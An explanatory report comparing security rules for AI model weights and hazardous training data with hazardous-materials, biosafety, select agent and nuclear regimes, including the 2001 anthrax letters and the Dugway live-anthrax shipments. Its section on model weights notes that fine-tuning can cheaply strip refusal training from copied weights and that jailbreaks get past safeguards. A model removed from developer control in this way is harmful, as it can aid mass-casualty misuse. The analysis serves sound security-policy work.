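# Handling rules for AI model weights and dangerous training data: what can be borrowed from hazardous-materials and biosafety regimes

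## What is being guarded, and what makes it hazardous?

Laboratories that grow dangerous pathogens, plants that process uranium and hauliers that move toxic chemicals all follow handling rules. These laws and working practices determine who may touch the material, where, after what instruction and under whose supervision. Companies that develop frontier AI, the most capable current AI models, now hold digital material that could also help someone cause mass harm. It consists of the models themselves, stored as files of numbers called weights, and a small share of the data the companies use to train and test them, such as measurements of what makes a virus spread. Anyone whose job gives them access to this material is a handler, but most AI handlers work under rules that their own employer wrote. Since 2023, some companies and researchers have looked to the older regimes, particularly biosafety,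 for guidance.

### Model weights

A current AI model is a very large mathematical function, and its weights are the numbers inside it that training adjusts. During training, a program repeatedly makes small changes to these numbers to improve the model's predictions on text and other data. When training stops, the developer saves the numbers to a file. The model's abilities depend on those numbers and on its architecture, a much shorter description of how they fit together.

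The American research organisation RAND (2024), in a study of how to protect weights from theft, put the size of frontier models in the terabytes. For example, Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released for free download in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion weights. Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, lists the download at 1.56 terabytes, or about four and a half bits per weight. A file of that size fits on one portable drive and would take about three and a half hours to send over a one-gigabit office connection.

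RAND says this bulk helps the defender, since a transfer of terabytes is easier to spot and stop than a small one. The architecture is much harder to protect because an engineer can memorize it and far more staff need to know it. This is one reason RAND concentrated on weights.

Another reason is that the weights are the product of all the money spent on developing a model. RAND cites estimates of $78 million for training OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Thieves who copy the weights avoid that expense, along with the research and data collection behind it, and need only the model's architecture and computers to run it. They may be able to infer the architecture from the structure of the weights, and RAND estimated the cost of running the model at under half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or part of one).

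Kimi K3 gives some idea of how little besides hardware keeps someone who has a model's weights from running it. Moonshot released the weights for free, so anyone may download the model, adapt it and run it on their own machines (Leung, 2026, *Moonshot AI releases full model weights of its Kimi K3*). When Willison wrote about the release, seven providers were already selling access to the model through OpenRouter, most of them at Moonshot's own price. Someone who stole a closed model's weights would need similarly powerful hardware, owned or rented, but wouldn't need anyone's permission to run the model.

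A paying customer of a closed model is in a very different position, because the customer never touches the weights. The customer's question travels to the developer's servers and the answer travels back, and the developer can check both on the way. On its policy page, Anthropic (2026), the company that develops the Claude models, keeps a description from October 2024 of four layers of checks that it planned for its more dangerous models:

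- controls on who gets which kind of access
- filters that screen questions and answers in real time
- slower and more thorough monitoring afterwards
- a rapid response to new jailbreaks, which are tricks that get a model past its safeguards

All four run on systems that the developer controls, so none of them travels with a stolen file.

Other safeguards stay with the weights when they are copied, because the developer builds them in by training the model to refuse certain requests. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) summarises research finding that fine-tuning, a short further round of training, can remove these safeguards with relatively few examples and leave the model's abilities intact. In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, Anthropic (2023) judged that refusal training could "almost certainly be fine-tuned away" for less than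 1% of what the model had cost to train. It therefore chose to grade models by their underlying knowledge and abilities, whether or not they would refuse to use them.

Once a copy of the weights leaves the developer's control, the developer cannot recall it, patch it or see how its new owner uses it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) adds that thieves have no reputation, legal position or customers to protect, whereas these concerns now push companies towards caution.

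RAND knew of at least one leak, and arguably a second, that put a leading model of the day permanently beyond its developer's control. The press reports it cites concern a Meta model in March 2023 and a model from the French company Mistral in January 2024. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* reports no known case of weight theft that had been confirmed and publicly documented as of December 2025. These accounts are consistent if a leak does not count as theft. The distinction matters little for handling rules, since the developer loses control of the file either way. Thefts may also have gone unnoticed, because a thief who copies a file leaves the original in place.

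### Dangerous training data

Most training data is harmless, and much of it would be impossible to guard. RAND points out that developers often scrape it from public sources or buy it from commercial suppliers, so they do not have exclusive control of it. Even within biology, only a tiny fraction of the field is worrying, according to *BioTIER* (2026), a set of questions for testing whether AI models refuse dangerous requests. That fraction covers how to obtain dangerous pathogens, get round biosecurity measures or engineer an agent that could start a pandemic.

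That fraction matters because a model's abilities depend on the data used to train it. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and Hanke, 2026) builds its case for data controls on this point. It argues that because computing power and code are now widely accessible, controlling data may be among the most effective ways left to slow the spread of dangerous biological abilities in AI. The paper proposes grading pathogen data into five Biosecurity Data Levels. It also reports that more than 100 researchers endorsed data controls at the 50th anniversary of the 1975 Asilomar conference, where biologists agreed on precautions for genetic engineering.

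Such data is hard to guard partly because a skilled person can use some of it directly, without a model. A table of laboratory measurements may also be a very small file, so it would lack the protection that RAND sees in the large size of model weights.

A company could avoid training its models on any of this and still hold dangerous material, because its safety work needs some, most obviously for test sets. *BioTIER* sorts biological content into three tiers: a model should refuse the most dangerous tier for everyone, may answer the middle tier for verified researchers, and can answer the lowest tier freely. AI developers are to have the benchmark for testing models before release, while people in the biosecurity community who want the top tier would have to pass additional in-depth vetting. This caution is reasonable because a list of the questions that experts most want a model to refuse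 also shows which questions are worth asking.

Misuse filters create a second stock, because they are AI models that learn what to block from examples. In October 2024, Anthropic planned to keep its filters current with data from its monitoring, from its bug bounty (payments to outsiders who find ways round the safeguards) and from red-teaming, in which testers attack the system on purpose. The company therefore has to keep records of attempts to break its safeguards, and the record of a successful attempt may contain both the method and the harmful answer it produced. The 2023 policy also required the company to retain questions and answers, including those from its own staff's use, for at least 30 days at the first level it regarded as seriously dangerous. A vaccine laboratory has a similar problem, because it needs the live strain for its protective work.

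### What the older regimes have in common

The rules for pathogens, nuclear material and dangerous chemicals developed separately and differ considerably in law and strictness, but five elements recur in them. Authorities grade the hazard, so that staff know how much care a package needs before it arrives. Operators contain the material in rooms, cabinets, casks or vaults, with stronger containment for higher grades. Employers and regulators require background checks, instruction or proof of competence before people handle the material. Custodians record who held each item, when, and who received it next. Inspectors check the site and its records against the rules, and someone has the power to stop the work if they don't comply.

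### How biosafety levels came into AI

The comparison entered company policy in September 2023 with Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy. The policy was built around AI Safety Levels, which it described as "modeled loosely after" the US government's biosafety levels, the four grades of laboratory containment for work with infectious agents. Each level required stricter measures than the one below it. Level 1 covered models that plainly posed no risk of catastrophe, such as a program that only plays chess. Anthropic placed Claude 2 at level 2. Level 3 was for models that would substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse or that showed early signs of acting autonomously. Anthropic left the higher levels to be defined later.

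The policy also borrowed some of its vocabulary from biosafety. It distinguished the risks of deploying a model from "containment risks", which arise from merely possessing one. A biosafety officer thinks about a virus stock the same way, because it needs protection even when nobody is working with it.

The policy adopted grading and containment from the older regimes, but few of their rules on people. It promised regular security training for all employees, a programme against insider threats, access to weights only for those whose job required it, and, from level 3, controls that need more than one person to act. It did not require employees to pass a background check before handling weights, or to hold a certificate of competence. Yet it did anticipate vetting outsiders, such as cancer researchers who might need a model with potentially harmful biological abilities. By October 2024 Anthropic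 was planning several clearance levels for staff and a classification of its data, which would bring it somewhat closer to the older regimes.

Other developers adopted grading without the comparison to laboratories. OpenAI's scale ran from "low" to "critical", and Google DeepMind defined "Critical Capability Levels"; the passages that *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024) reproduces from the two companies' policies do not mention biosafety levels. Anthropic has since partly given up its AI Safety Levels, the element that AI borrowed most directly from biosafety. The version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July keeps the levels as a name for the protections on existing models but drops them for future ones, because a fixed list of controls proved "overly rigid".

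### Where a file differs from a flask

Model weights are hard to guard partly because they can be copied while the original stays in place. A careful inventory will show that a canister of plutonium has been stolen, but not that a file of weights has been copied. Pathogens are an intermediate case, since a thief has to take some material but can grow a whole culture from a trace too small to show up in an inventory. Custody records that only show when something is missing will need some other signal to protect weights.

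A developer also has to discover how hazardous its model is, whereas a laboratory that receives a sample of Ebola virus knows what it has and can look up the grade. Anthropic conceded in its 2023 policy that the highest biosafety levels include specific pathogens that exist today, while its own higher levels described systems that nobody had built, so the company would be "building the airplane while flying it". It also acknowledged that no test could put a true upper limit on what a model can do.

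Experience has made it look harder to judge how hazardous a model is. When Anthropic (2026) announced version 3.0 of the policy in February 2026, it described a "zone of ambiguity" around biological risk. Its models passed most of the quick tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests did not establish that the risk was high. The company had supported a large trial in a real laboratory to find out, and the results were still ambiguous, partly because more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. A grading system for weights has to assign a level despite this uncertainty, and handlers may work with a model for some time before anyone knows which level is right.

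The last difference is economic. A high-containment laboratory can do its work with a few trained people behind several locked doors and loses little by keeping everyone else out, whereas a commercial model makes money by answering very large numbers of people at any hour. RAND lists this need for constant online availability among its basic assumptions because it limits how far a company can isolate the machines that hold the weights. However, access to weights can be restricted in a way that access to a virus cannot, because studying a virus requires someone to hold a sample, while most people who use a model, including most of the developer's own staff, do not need to read the full weights. RAND expects that interfaces designed to resist copying can serve them instead, which could considerably reduce the number of people with direct access. Some engineers would still need that access to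 maintain the machines behind the interface, and those machines have to stay connected to the outside world during the work.

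## How do the rules for dangerous materials work?

A tube of anthrax bacteria in an American laboratory falls under three sets of rules. Biosafety guidance covers how staff work with it, the select agent regulations cover who may possess it, and the hazardous-materials regulations cover how it is shipped. Nuclear material falls under a separate regime that controls quantities and people more tightly.

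### Hazardous-materials transport

Parts 171 to 180 of title 49 of the Code of Federal Regulations govern the transport of petrol, fireworks, chlorine and virus samples. The system depends heavily on the shipper, meaning whoever offers the goods for transport. PHMSA, the Department of Transportation agency in charge of these rules, makes the shipper responsible for finding out what a material contains, identifying its hazards and describing it correctly. Carriers have to rely on that description because they don't normally open the packages.

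A shipper first identifies the kind of danger a material poses. *Hazardous material classes and index to hazard class definitions*, in the eCFR, the government's continuously updated online text of its regulations, lists nine classes. Explosives are class 1, gases are class 2 and radioactive material is class 7, while infectious substances share class 6 with poisons, as Division 6.2. The numbers don't rank the classes by danger, so a separate rule decides how to classify a material with several hazards, unless the regulations list it by name. That rule, *Classification of a material having more than one hazard*, generally puts radioactivity first and puts poisonous gas ahead of flammable gas, so a gas that is both poisonous and flammable is shipped as a poisonous gas.

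Packing groups show how dangerous a substance is within its class. Group I is for great danger, II for medium and III for minor, and more dangerous substances need stronger packaging. Gases, radioactive material and infectious substances have other scales instead. An infectious substance belongs to Category A if exposure to it could permanently disable or kill an otherwise healthy person or animal, and to Category B if not.

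Most of this information is in the Hazardous Materials Table, which PHMSA calls the backbone of the regulations. Each entry gives a standard shipping name and an identification number, and refers the shipper to the packaging, labels and quantity limits that apply. The shipper copies the name, number, class and packing group onto a shipping paper and adds the quantity and an emergency telephone number. The shipping-paper rules in the Code of Federal Regulations (2023) also require the shipper to certify that the goods are properly classified, packed and labelled. A truck driver keeps the paper within reach so that firefighters at a crash can find out what is on board.

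Everyone who ships or carries certain cargoes must also have a written security plan. The eCFR's *Safety and Security Plans*, in its text of June 2026, requires one for any quantity of a material that is poisonous to inhale, and for any regulated select agent. Many other materials need a plan only above 3,000 kilograms or 3,000 litres in a single packaging. The plan must give the responsible senior manager's job title and describe how the company will confirm information from job applicants, keep unauthorised people away from the cargo and protect shipments on the way. The company must review the plan every year and show it to transport or homeland security officials on request. Employees may see only the parts they carry out, and only if they have a "demonstrated need to know".

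Railways that carry certain explosives, bulk inhalation poisons or some other high-risk loads must also compare the routes they use for them with practicable alternatives each year and choose the one with the least overall safety and security risk. If federal officials find that a chosen route is not the safest and most secure one available, they may order the railway to use another.

To vet staff, the security plan only requires the employer to confirm the information on a job application. Under separate licensing rules, the Transportation Security Administration also runs background checks on truck drivers who carry select agents or enough hazardous material to need warning placards on the vehicle.

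### Biosafety levels

CDC's *Biosafety in Microbiological and Biomedical Laboratories (BMBL) 6th Edition* is the main American guide to laboratory safety. CDC, the federal public health agency, publishes the manual with the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main government funder of medical research. It describes four biosafety levels, each a package of working practices, equipment and building features:

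- BSL-1 is for organisms that are not known to make healthy adults ill. Staff work at an open bench and wash their hands afterwards.
- BSL-2 is for moderate hazards, such as *Salmonella*. The laboratory restricts entry during work, and staff use a ventilated safety cabinet for any procedure that could throw droplets into the air.
- BSL-3 is for organisms that can cause serious or lethal disease when someone inhales them, such as the tuberculosis bacterium. Two sets of self-closing doors separate the laboratory from the corridor, air flows inwards, and staff open containers only inside a cabinet.
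- BSL-4 is for exotic and often fatal agents, such as Ebola virus. Staff wear suits with their own air supply or reach into sealed cabinets through built-in gloves.

The level depends on the planned work as well as the organism. Under the manual's chapter *Biological Risk Assessment*, the laboratory also considers which activities could expose someone, how likely an infection would be and how bad the consequences would be. For anthrax bacteria, for example, the manual has recommended BSL-2 for culturing a patient's sample, but BSL-3 for growing the bacteria in large volumes or for work likely to make them airborne. In a draft of its own laboratory manual, the World Health Organization (WHO) said that earlier editions had left readers with the misconception that an organism's risk group directly determines the laboratory's level, when the procedure and the competence of the staff also affect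 the risk.

The people closest to the work make the assessment, mainly the laboratory director and the principal investigator, the scientist who leads the project. They share responsibility for it with an institutional biosafety committee, a panel at the university or company. CDC's reason for leaving so much to local judgement is that no single document could anticipate every combination of risk and precaution.

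The manual is advisory, but it has some legal force through other rules, because a laboratory that holds select agents must have a written biosafety plan and should consider the manual when writing it. NIH also attaches conditions to its funding, currently through guidelines on genetically engineered material. In August 2026, NIH announced a draft replacement for these guidelines on its *Biosafety and Biosecurity Policy* page, with comments open until 19 October. The draft would extend oversight to all biohazards and, according to NIH's *Request for Comment*, remove unnecessary administrative requirements for low-risk research.

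Federal policy on the riskiest experiments has also moved towards assessing the work itself. In July 2026 the White House released a policy that ends federal support for "dangerous" gain-of-function research, in which scientists alter an agent in ways that make it more harmful or transmissible. Cobb (2026), in *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research*, describes a change from relying on a limited list of pathogens to considering the research's potential consequences. CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* reported that the policy was due to take effect in mid-November and did not yet cover privately funded work. The American Society for Microbiology objected that the policy's broad categories would hamper the response to outbreaks.

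### The select agent programme

The select agent programme regulates possession itself. CDC and the Department of Agriculture's Animal and Plant Health Inspection Service (APHIS) run it. Their lists name the pathogens and toxins that could severely threaten public health, animals or crops. The eCFR's *Select Agents and Toxins* (text of August 2026) has 44 entries on the two lists that concern human health and marks 13 of them as Tier 1, including the organisms that cause anthrax, plague and smallpox. CDC's *Possession, Use, and Transfer of Select Agents and Toxins* (2012) created this tier for agents with the greatest risk of deliberate misuse and the most potential for mass casualties or for devastating effects on the economy, infrastructure or public confidence.

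The agencies review the lists every two years. CDC's *Possession, Use, and Transfer of Select Agents and Toxins* (2024) completed the latest round of changes in December 2024 but left other proposed amendments to the regulations to be handled separately. One of the changes moved Nipah virus into Tier 1 (Federal Select Agent Program, *Changes to the Select Agent and Toxin List*).

The lists set quantity limits and exemptions as well as naming agents. A scientist may hold up to 1 milligram of botulinum toxin or 1,000 milligrams of ricin without registering. The government can exempt a weakened strain, but the exemption lapses if anyone restores or enhances the strain's virulence. The lists also cover DNA or RNA that can produce an infectious form of a listed virus. They do not include the genetic sequence as a text file, so someone who downloads the sequence has not acquired a select agent.

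A laboratory must register before it acquires anything on the lists. Its certificate covers one physical location, named agents and specified activities, and lasts for up to three years. The laboratory needs approval before making any change, such as adding an agent or replacing key staff. It must also appoint a Responsible Official with the authority to enforce the rules. The official must be physically present at the site and arrange a yearly inspection of every registered room. If the official leaves, the laboratory must tell the government immediately, and it may keep using its agents only if it appoints an approved successor.

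Each person with access then needs federal approval, which follows a security risk assessment. The regulation assigns the assessment to the Attorney General, but in practice the FBI carries it out. The FBI checks whether the applicant falls into a category that Congress has barred from handling select agents, such as fugitives, people convicted of serious crimes and unlawful drug users. The government must refuse anyone in these categories, and it may refuse someone whom a law enforcement or intelligence agency reasonably suspects of involvement in terrorism or of working for a foreign power. Approval lasts for at most three years, and applicants can appeal against a refusal.

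The rules count anyone with "the ability to gain possession" of an agent as having access, so a colleague who can open the freezer needs approval even if they never touch the agent. Cleaners and repair staff may enter without approval only if an approved person escorts them continuously wherever they might reach an agent. A similar definition for model weights would cover administrators who could copy the file, as well as the researchers who use it.

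The FBI's check mostly covers a person's past. For Tier 1 agents, the laboratory must also do its own suitability assessment before granting access and keep monitoring the person afterwards. Staff report incidents or conditions that could affect their own or a colleague's reliability, and everyone attends a yearly briefing on insider threats. However, the regulation does not specify what the assessment must examine. One laboratory could interview former employers at length while another looked mainly at personnel files, as long as each had written procedures and followed them.

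Tier 1 agents also need stronger physical protection. At least three barriers must separate an intruder from the agent, and any unoccupied registered area must have an alarm system. Guards or police must be able to arrive within 15 minutes of an alarm, or the barriers must hold an intruder until they do. Smallpox virus has its own requirements, including a perimeter fence, guards on site at all times and a Top Secret clearance for anyone who works with it unescorted.

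The inventory rules differ for toxins and living organisms. For a toxin, the laboratory records the initial and current amounts, and who used how much and when. For an organism, it inventories only samples in long-term storage, such as vials in a freezer, and records their strain, source, location and the name of anyone who moved them. This difference makes sense because a culture grows, while a toxin's weight stays the same. The laboratory must recount its stored agents when a collection moves, when a principal investigator arrives or leaves, and after a theft or loss.

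Federal inspectors may arrive without notice and copy any relevant record. If the government suspends or revokes a registration, the laboratory must immediately stop all work with the agent and secure it. A revocation stays in force during an appeal. Laboratories must also report every theft or loss immediately, even if they later recover the material.

### One vial's journey

Suppose a university laboratory wants a culture of anthrax bacteria from a government laboratory in another state. Both hold certificates that cover the bacterium. Everyone who will handle the unpacked vial has federal approval and has passed the suitability assessment at their own laboratory.

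To request a transfer, the receiving laboratory's Responsible Official fills in the first section of APHIS/CDC Form 2, the Federal Select Agent Program's *Request to Transfer Select Agents and Toxins*, usually through an online system. The official identifies the sender, the agent, the carrier and the scientist who will be responsible for the culture, and states whether the culture came from a restricted experiment, such as one that made an agent resistant to drugs. The official signs under a warning that a false statement can lead to fines or prison.

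Staff at CDC or APHIS check the request against the registrations and either approve or refuse it. An approval covers one transfer within 30 days and becomes void if any of the facts it was based on change. For example, if the university's certificate lapsed during the second week, the vial could not be shipped.

At the sending laboratory, an approved scientist takes the vial from the freezer and records the removal in the inventory. An approved person then packs it in two watertight containers, one inside the other, and places these in a rigid outer box. If the packing happens outside the laboratory, such as in a central mail room, chain-of-custody papers must document the handover, and the packing area must be on the certificate and meet the Tier 1 security rules.

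In the second section of Form 2, the sender enters the number of vials, their total volume, the packer's name and the tracking number. The sender also names the person at the university they have told to expect the parcel. A signed copy goes inside the box and another goes to the government.

When one laboratory ships anthrax to another, the outside of the box carries both laboratories' names and addresses, an infectious-substance label and the contact details of a responsible person. It doesn't mention anthrax, and the shipping description uses the generic words "suspected Category A infectious substance" instead of the bacterium's name. The Federal Select Agent Program's *FAQ* calls this being "lost in the crowd", because the box looks like any other shipment of its class. It can wait with other parcels in the shipping area without chain-of-custody papers.

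A commercial courier's staff can carry the box without select agent approval, but an employee who delivers it by hand needs approval. While the courier has the box, the safeguards are the courier's security plan, the tracking number and the plain label. If the box breaks or leaks, whoever has it must call the National Response Center, the federal emergency line, within 12 hours and send the Department of Transportation a written report within 30 days.

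Under the Federal Select Agent Program's *Request to Transfer Select Agents and Toxins APHIS/CDC Form 2 Instructions*, the recipient of a shipment is the person who opens the package in suitable containment and verifies the contents, so a vial has not officially arrived when the box reaches a university's loading dock. The recipient needs federal approval and checks the vials against the sender's list. The university's Responsible Official then signs the third section of the form and submits it within two business days. If the parcel is more than 48 hours late, or the contents do not match the list, the university must alert the government immediately. A theft or loss also requires Form 3, the incident report.

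The university adds the vial to its own inventory, and both laboratories keep their records for at least three years. An inspector could use those records to trace the vial from one freezer to the other. But if someone at the sending laboratory had secretly grown a second culture from the same stock a week earlier, Form 2 would still be in order and the number of vials would still match.

### Nuclear material

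Nuclear rules can depend much more on quantity because plutonium and uranium do not reproduce. In the 2011 revision of its recommendations on physical protection, the International Atomic Energy Agency sorts fresh material into three main categories. Uranium-235 is the form of uranium that sustains a chain reaction, and enrichment raises its share above the 0.7% found in nature. Uranium weights in this table count only the uranium-235.

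| Material | Category I | Category II | Category III |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plutonium | 2 kg or more | Over 500 g, under 2 kg | Over 15 g, up to 500 g |
| Uranium enriched to 20% or more | 5 kg or more | Over 1 kg, under 5 kg | Over 15 g, up to 1 kg |
| Uranium enriched to between 10% and 20% | None | 10 kg or more | Over 1 kg, under 10 kg |
| Uranium enriched to less than 10% | None | None | 10 kg or more |

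The categories reflect how useful the material would be to someone building a bomb and, to some extent, how hard it would be to steal. Spent reactor fuel can drop one category while it remains intensely radioactive, because a thief could not carry it safely. The US Department of Energy, which runs the country's nuclear weapons sites, also considers the material's form. An assembled weapon is in the top category whatever it weighs, and pure metal ranks above a dilute solution. Small lots can add up to a higher category, so a site has to track the total in each area.

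Operators use material accountancy to check that their stock is still there. They divide the plant into areas and measure what enters and leaves each one. Staff also take a physical inventory at set intervals, and more often for the higher categories. They weigh, sample or scan the contents and compare the result with the records. They can count a container with an intact tamper-evident seal without measuring it again. Small discrepancies are normal because no measurement is exact and some material sticks to pipes and filters, but larger ones trigger an investigation.

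A periodic inventory can only reveal a theft after it happens, so sites also use the two-person rule to prevent theft. At least two authorised people must be present for sensitive work, such as opening a vault that holds Category I material, and each must know enough about the task to recognise an unauthorised act by the other. The select agent regulations have no equivalent rule, so an approved scientist may work alone with a Tier 1 agent.

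The Department of Energy's Human Reliability Program (10 CFR part 712) has the most demanding checks on people. It covers jobs with access to Category I material or nuclear explosives, among others. Candidates need a Q clearance, the department's highest, before entering the programme. A supervisor then reviews the candidate's conduct, medical staff assess their physical and mental health, a manager evaluates the results and a security official examines the whole file. All four reviews are repeated every year. Participants also take random drug and alcohol tests.

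Between these reviews, a supervisor who has reason to doubt someone's reliability must immediately take them off the sensitive work. The removal is a precaution, not a finding against the person. In principle, this makes it easier to act on a divorce, a new medication or a spell of odd behaviour, none of which would show up in a criminal record check.

The Department of Energy's programme is separate from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's rules for civilian plants. A May 2025 executive order gave the commission 18 months to finish revising its regulations, so the civilian requirements may differ from older descriptions.

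### The four regimes compared

The regimes differ most over who decides whether people can be trusted with the material. A hazmat employer can largely decide for itself, a select agent laboratory shares the decision with the FBI, and the Department of Energy reviews staff in its most sensitive positions every year. Custody records vary with the material. Nuclear operators measure it, select agent laboratories mostly count containers of it, and hauliers track packages without looking inside.

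| | Hazardous-materials transport | Biosafety levels | Select agent programme | Nuclear material |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Grading | Nine classes by kind of danger; packing groups by severity | Four levels, set by organism, procedure and staff competence | Listed or unlisted; Tier 1 for the worst; extra rules for smallpox | Categories by type and quantity; also by form at Department of Energy sites |
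| Containment | Packaging to match the hazard; security plan for some cargoes | Cabinets, airflow, protective clothing and building design | Biosafety plan; for Tier 1, three barriers and an alarm | Vaults, barriers and armed guards for the highest category |
| Checks on people | Employer confirms job applications; instruction for staff; federal check for some drivers | Instruction and competence; no federal background check | FBI assessment and instruction; for Tier 1, the laboratory's own continuing assessment | Clearance; yearly medical, management and security review; two-person rule |
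| Custody | Shipping papers and tracking | Advice on inventories | Inventory of stored agents; prior approval and Form 2 for transfers | Regular measurement of stock against the books |
| Inspection and power to stop work | Officials can demand security plans and change rail routes | Institutional committees; funders can attach conditions | Inspections without notice; government can suspend or revoke registration | Government inspections; supervisors must remove doubtful staff at once |

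## How well have those rules worked?

Of the four regimes, the select agent programme has some of the most useful statistics, because laboratories must report every theft, loss and release of a listed agent. The yearly figures look reassuring, but the best-known failures look much worse and happened at institutions with long experience of dangerous material.

### Thefts, losses and releases

In its report for 2024, the Federal Select Agent Program counted 230 registered organisations and 8,902 people approved to handle the agents. The program carried out 196 inspections that year, and laboratories reported no thefts, nine losses and 273 releases. CDC's *Joint Federal Select Agent Program Reports* still listed this as the newest annual report in mid-2026.

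A theft is an unauthorised taking. A loss is any failure to account for an agent, and the cause is usually clerical. In eight of the nine cases in 2024, staff had used or destroyed the material without updating the inventory, or had made some other record-keeping error. The laboratory recovered the material in the ninth case. A release is any event that exposes a worker or lets an agent past the primary barriers, such as a safety cabinet. A needlestick therefore counts as a release, even if no agent leaves the room.

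Hospitals and other unregistered laboratories reported 190 of the 273 releases, typically after someone had worked on a patient's sample at an open bench before anyone knew what was in it. These laboratories offered medical monitoring or treatment to 876 people, while registered laboratories offered it to 69. Much of this difference could exist because staff in a registered laboratory know which organism they are handling and a hospital technician often doesn't, so it isn't strong evidence that the rules work.

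The programme reports that no worker in a regulated laboratory has died from work with select agents since it began in 2003, and that it knows of no resulting illness among the general public. But in one earlier year, CDC confirmed five releases only because seven laboratory workers became sick. Two of those releases were exposures to a poultry virus that gave people conjunctivitis.

Comparing years is difficult. Department of Agriculture figures for 2018 show eight losses, 193 releases and again no thefts (USDA, 2022). The FBI found no sign of a crime in any of the eight losses. The increase to 273 releases by 2024 could reflect more accidents, more careful reporting or more diagnoses of the listed diseases. The count also depends on which agents are listed, since releases of an agent are no longer reported once it is removed.

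The programme told the FBI about 14 security matters in 2024. These included the nine losses, two discoveries of agents that were outside registered space or not listed in the inventory, a trespasser who did not reach a registered area, and a suspected phishing email. The programme granted 4,210 approvals for access and barred 18 people, mostly because of their immigration status or a criminal conviction. It did not suspend or revoke any registrations, although it referred one organisation for investigation over its inventory and records. Either widespread compliance or lenient enforcement could produce these figures.

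### The 2001 anthrax letters

In September and October 2001, someone posted at least five envelopes of anthrax spores to two US senators and several news organisations. At least 22 people caught anthrax and five of them died. After seven years the FBI concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, a microbiologist who had worked on anthrax for two decades at USAMRIID, the US Army's infectious disease laboratory in Maryland. Ivins died by suicide in July 2008 while prosecutors were preparing to seek an indictment, so the case never went to trial.

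The Department of Justice's *Amerithrax Investigative Summary* (2010) traced the spores to a flask labelled RMR-1029. Ivins had created this stock in 1997, mostly from spores grown at Dugway Proving Ground, an army test site in Utah, and kept it in a walk-in refrigerator at USAMRIID. He was authorised to use it and was its sole custodian. Federal law then regulated transfers of select agents between laboratories but not their possession, so the registration and FBI checks required today did not yet exist. USAMRIID had its own controls, including a log for the flask, electronic records of who entered the containment suite, and security clearances.

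Ivins kept the flask's log himself. Investigators later found an arithmetic error of 100 millilitres and 14 withdrawals that he had not recorded, some for his own work and some for colleagues. About 220 millilitres of a stock that had started at roughly one litre were unaccounted for, and nobody had compared the log with the flask in time to notice.

Even a perfect log might not have revealed the theft. The National Research Council, which reviewed the FBI's science for the National Academies, found that the powder could not have come straight from the flask. If RMR-1029 was the source, someone had grown at least one new batch from it, which would have required only a small sample. A Sandia National Laboratories team that reviewed security at USAMRIID in 2002 saw little chance of detecting a small removal, because a malicious worker could grow more of the pathogen. ProPublica's *Secret reports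 with security spotty many had access to anthrax* later made the review public.

The entry records were much better. From January to July 2001, Ivins spent less than nine hours in the containment suite on evenings and weekends. In September he spent more than 31 hours there, and on each of the three nights before the first mailing window he was alone there for over two hours. He told investigators he went there to escape a difficult home life. These records helped the Department of Justice build its case and rule out other people, but only after the attacks. At the time, Ivins could work alone at night with the flask, the growth equipment and a machine that could dry the spores. A two-person rule like the one for nuclear material would have made this much harder.

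The checks on Ivins also failed. A court-ordered panel that studied his psychiatric records concluded in 2011 that he had a long history of mental illness when the laboratory hired him in 1980. According to the Associated Press (2011), the panel said this history would have disqualified him from holding a clearance, and therefore from access to anthrax, if officials had known about it. The Washington Times (2011) reported that Ivins had left his illness off medical forms and that officials had not followed up on his troubling behaviour. The clearance process therefore depended partly on what applicants chose to disclose.

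Ivins kept his laboratory access for a long time even while under investigation. *The Anthrax Files* (Rockwood, 2011) quotes an email in which he wrote that he had to leave the containment suites for several months after a hostile FBI interview in 2005. He evidently went back, because the laboratory did not revoke his access until November 2007, after the FBI had searched his home, according to an account published by Rutgers NJMS, a medical school. The FBI needed anthrax experts and Ivins was one of the country's best, so he had also helped to analyse the powder from one of the letters soon after the attacks.

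USAMRIID's wider security was poor as well. Sandia found that the institute's personnel database omitted 213 employees and still listed 80 people who had left. New staff could start work with dangerous germs before their background checks were complete. Army auditors found that two of the three laboratories at the base did not know about a regulation on hazardous biological material that had been in force for 22 years, and the third ignored it as outdated. In 2003 the army began to track its stocks more closely and to give staff with access to the containment suites regular medical, mental health and behavioural screening.

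Ivins's guilt remains less certain than the Department of Justice suggested. The National Research Council's 2011 review found that the genetic evidence was consistent with RMR-1029 as the source but did not prove it. The same mutations might have arisen independently in another stock, and not all laboratories had prepared their comparison samples the same way. The council also found no scientific basis for estimating how long the powder took to make, which could have been anywhere from two or three days to several months. It took no position on who sent the letters. The FBI replied that its case rested on the whole investigation, and the psychiatric panel thought Ivins's records supported the case against him.

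The security failures do not depend on the answer. They also help explain the doubt, because a laboratory that does not know who had access to a flask has trouble proving who took something from it. An AI company with incomplete records of who could read its weights would face the same problem after a leak.

### Live anthrax from Dugway

In May 2015, a private laboratory in Maryland grew live anthrax from a sample that Dugway had sent as dead. Laboratories use killed spores to develop detectors and diagnostic tests, and Dugway was a major supplier. A Pentagon review that July found that Dugway had sent samples containing small numbers of live spores to 86 laboratories in the United States and abroad over about 12 years. Officials then traced samples that those laboratories had passed on, which raised the count to nearly 200 laboratories. No one is known to have fallen ill.

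Dugway had a control for this. Its staff exposed each batch to gamma radiation, then tried to grow a small sample from it. If nothing grew, they treated the batch as dead. When investigators retested the batches Dugway still held, about half contained live spores.

Testing a small portion of a batch can easily miss a few live spores. Suppose ten remain and the laboratory tests one-twentieth of the batch. Each spore has a 95% chance of being outside the tested portion, so the chance of missing all ten is 0.95^10, or about 60%. With 50 live spores, the chance would still be about 8%. The Pentagon's reviewers found no single cause for the failure, but they criticised the lack of validated standards for killing spores and checking that they were dead.

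The error lasted so long partly because every later safeguard relied on this test. Dead anthrax is not a select agent, so once Dugway had declared a batch dead, it could send samples by ordinary courier, without a Form 2, to laboratories with no registration and no approved staff. The recipients had little reason to check whether the samples were live. The select agent regulations changed in 2017 to require a validated killing procedure and a certificate for the material.

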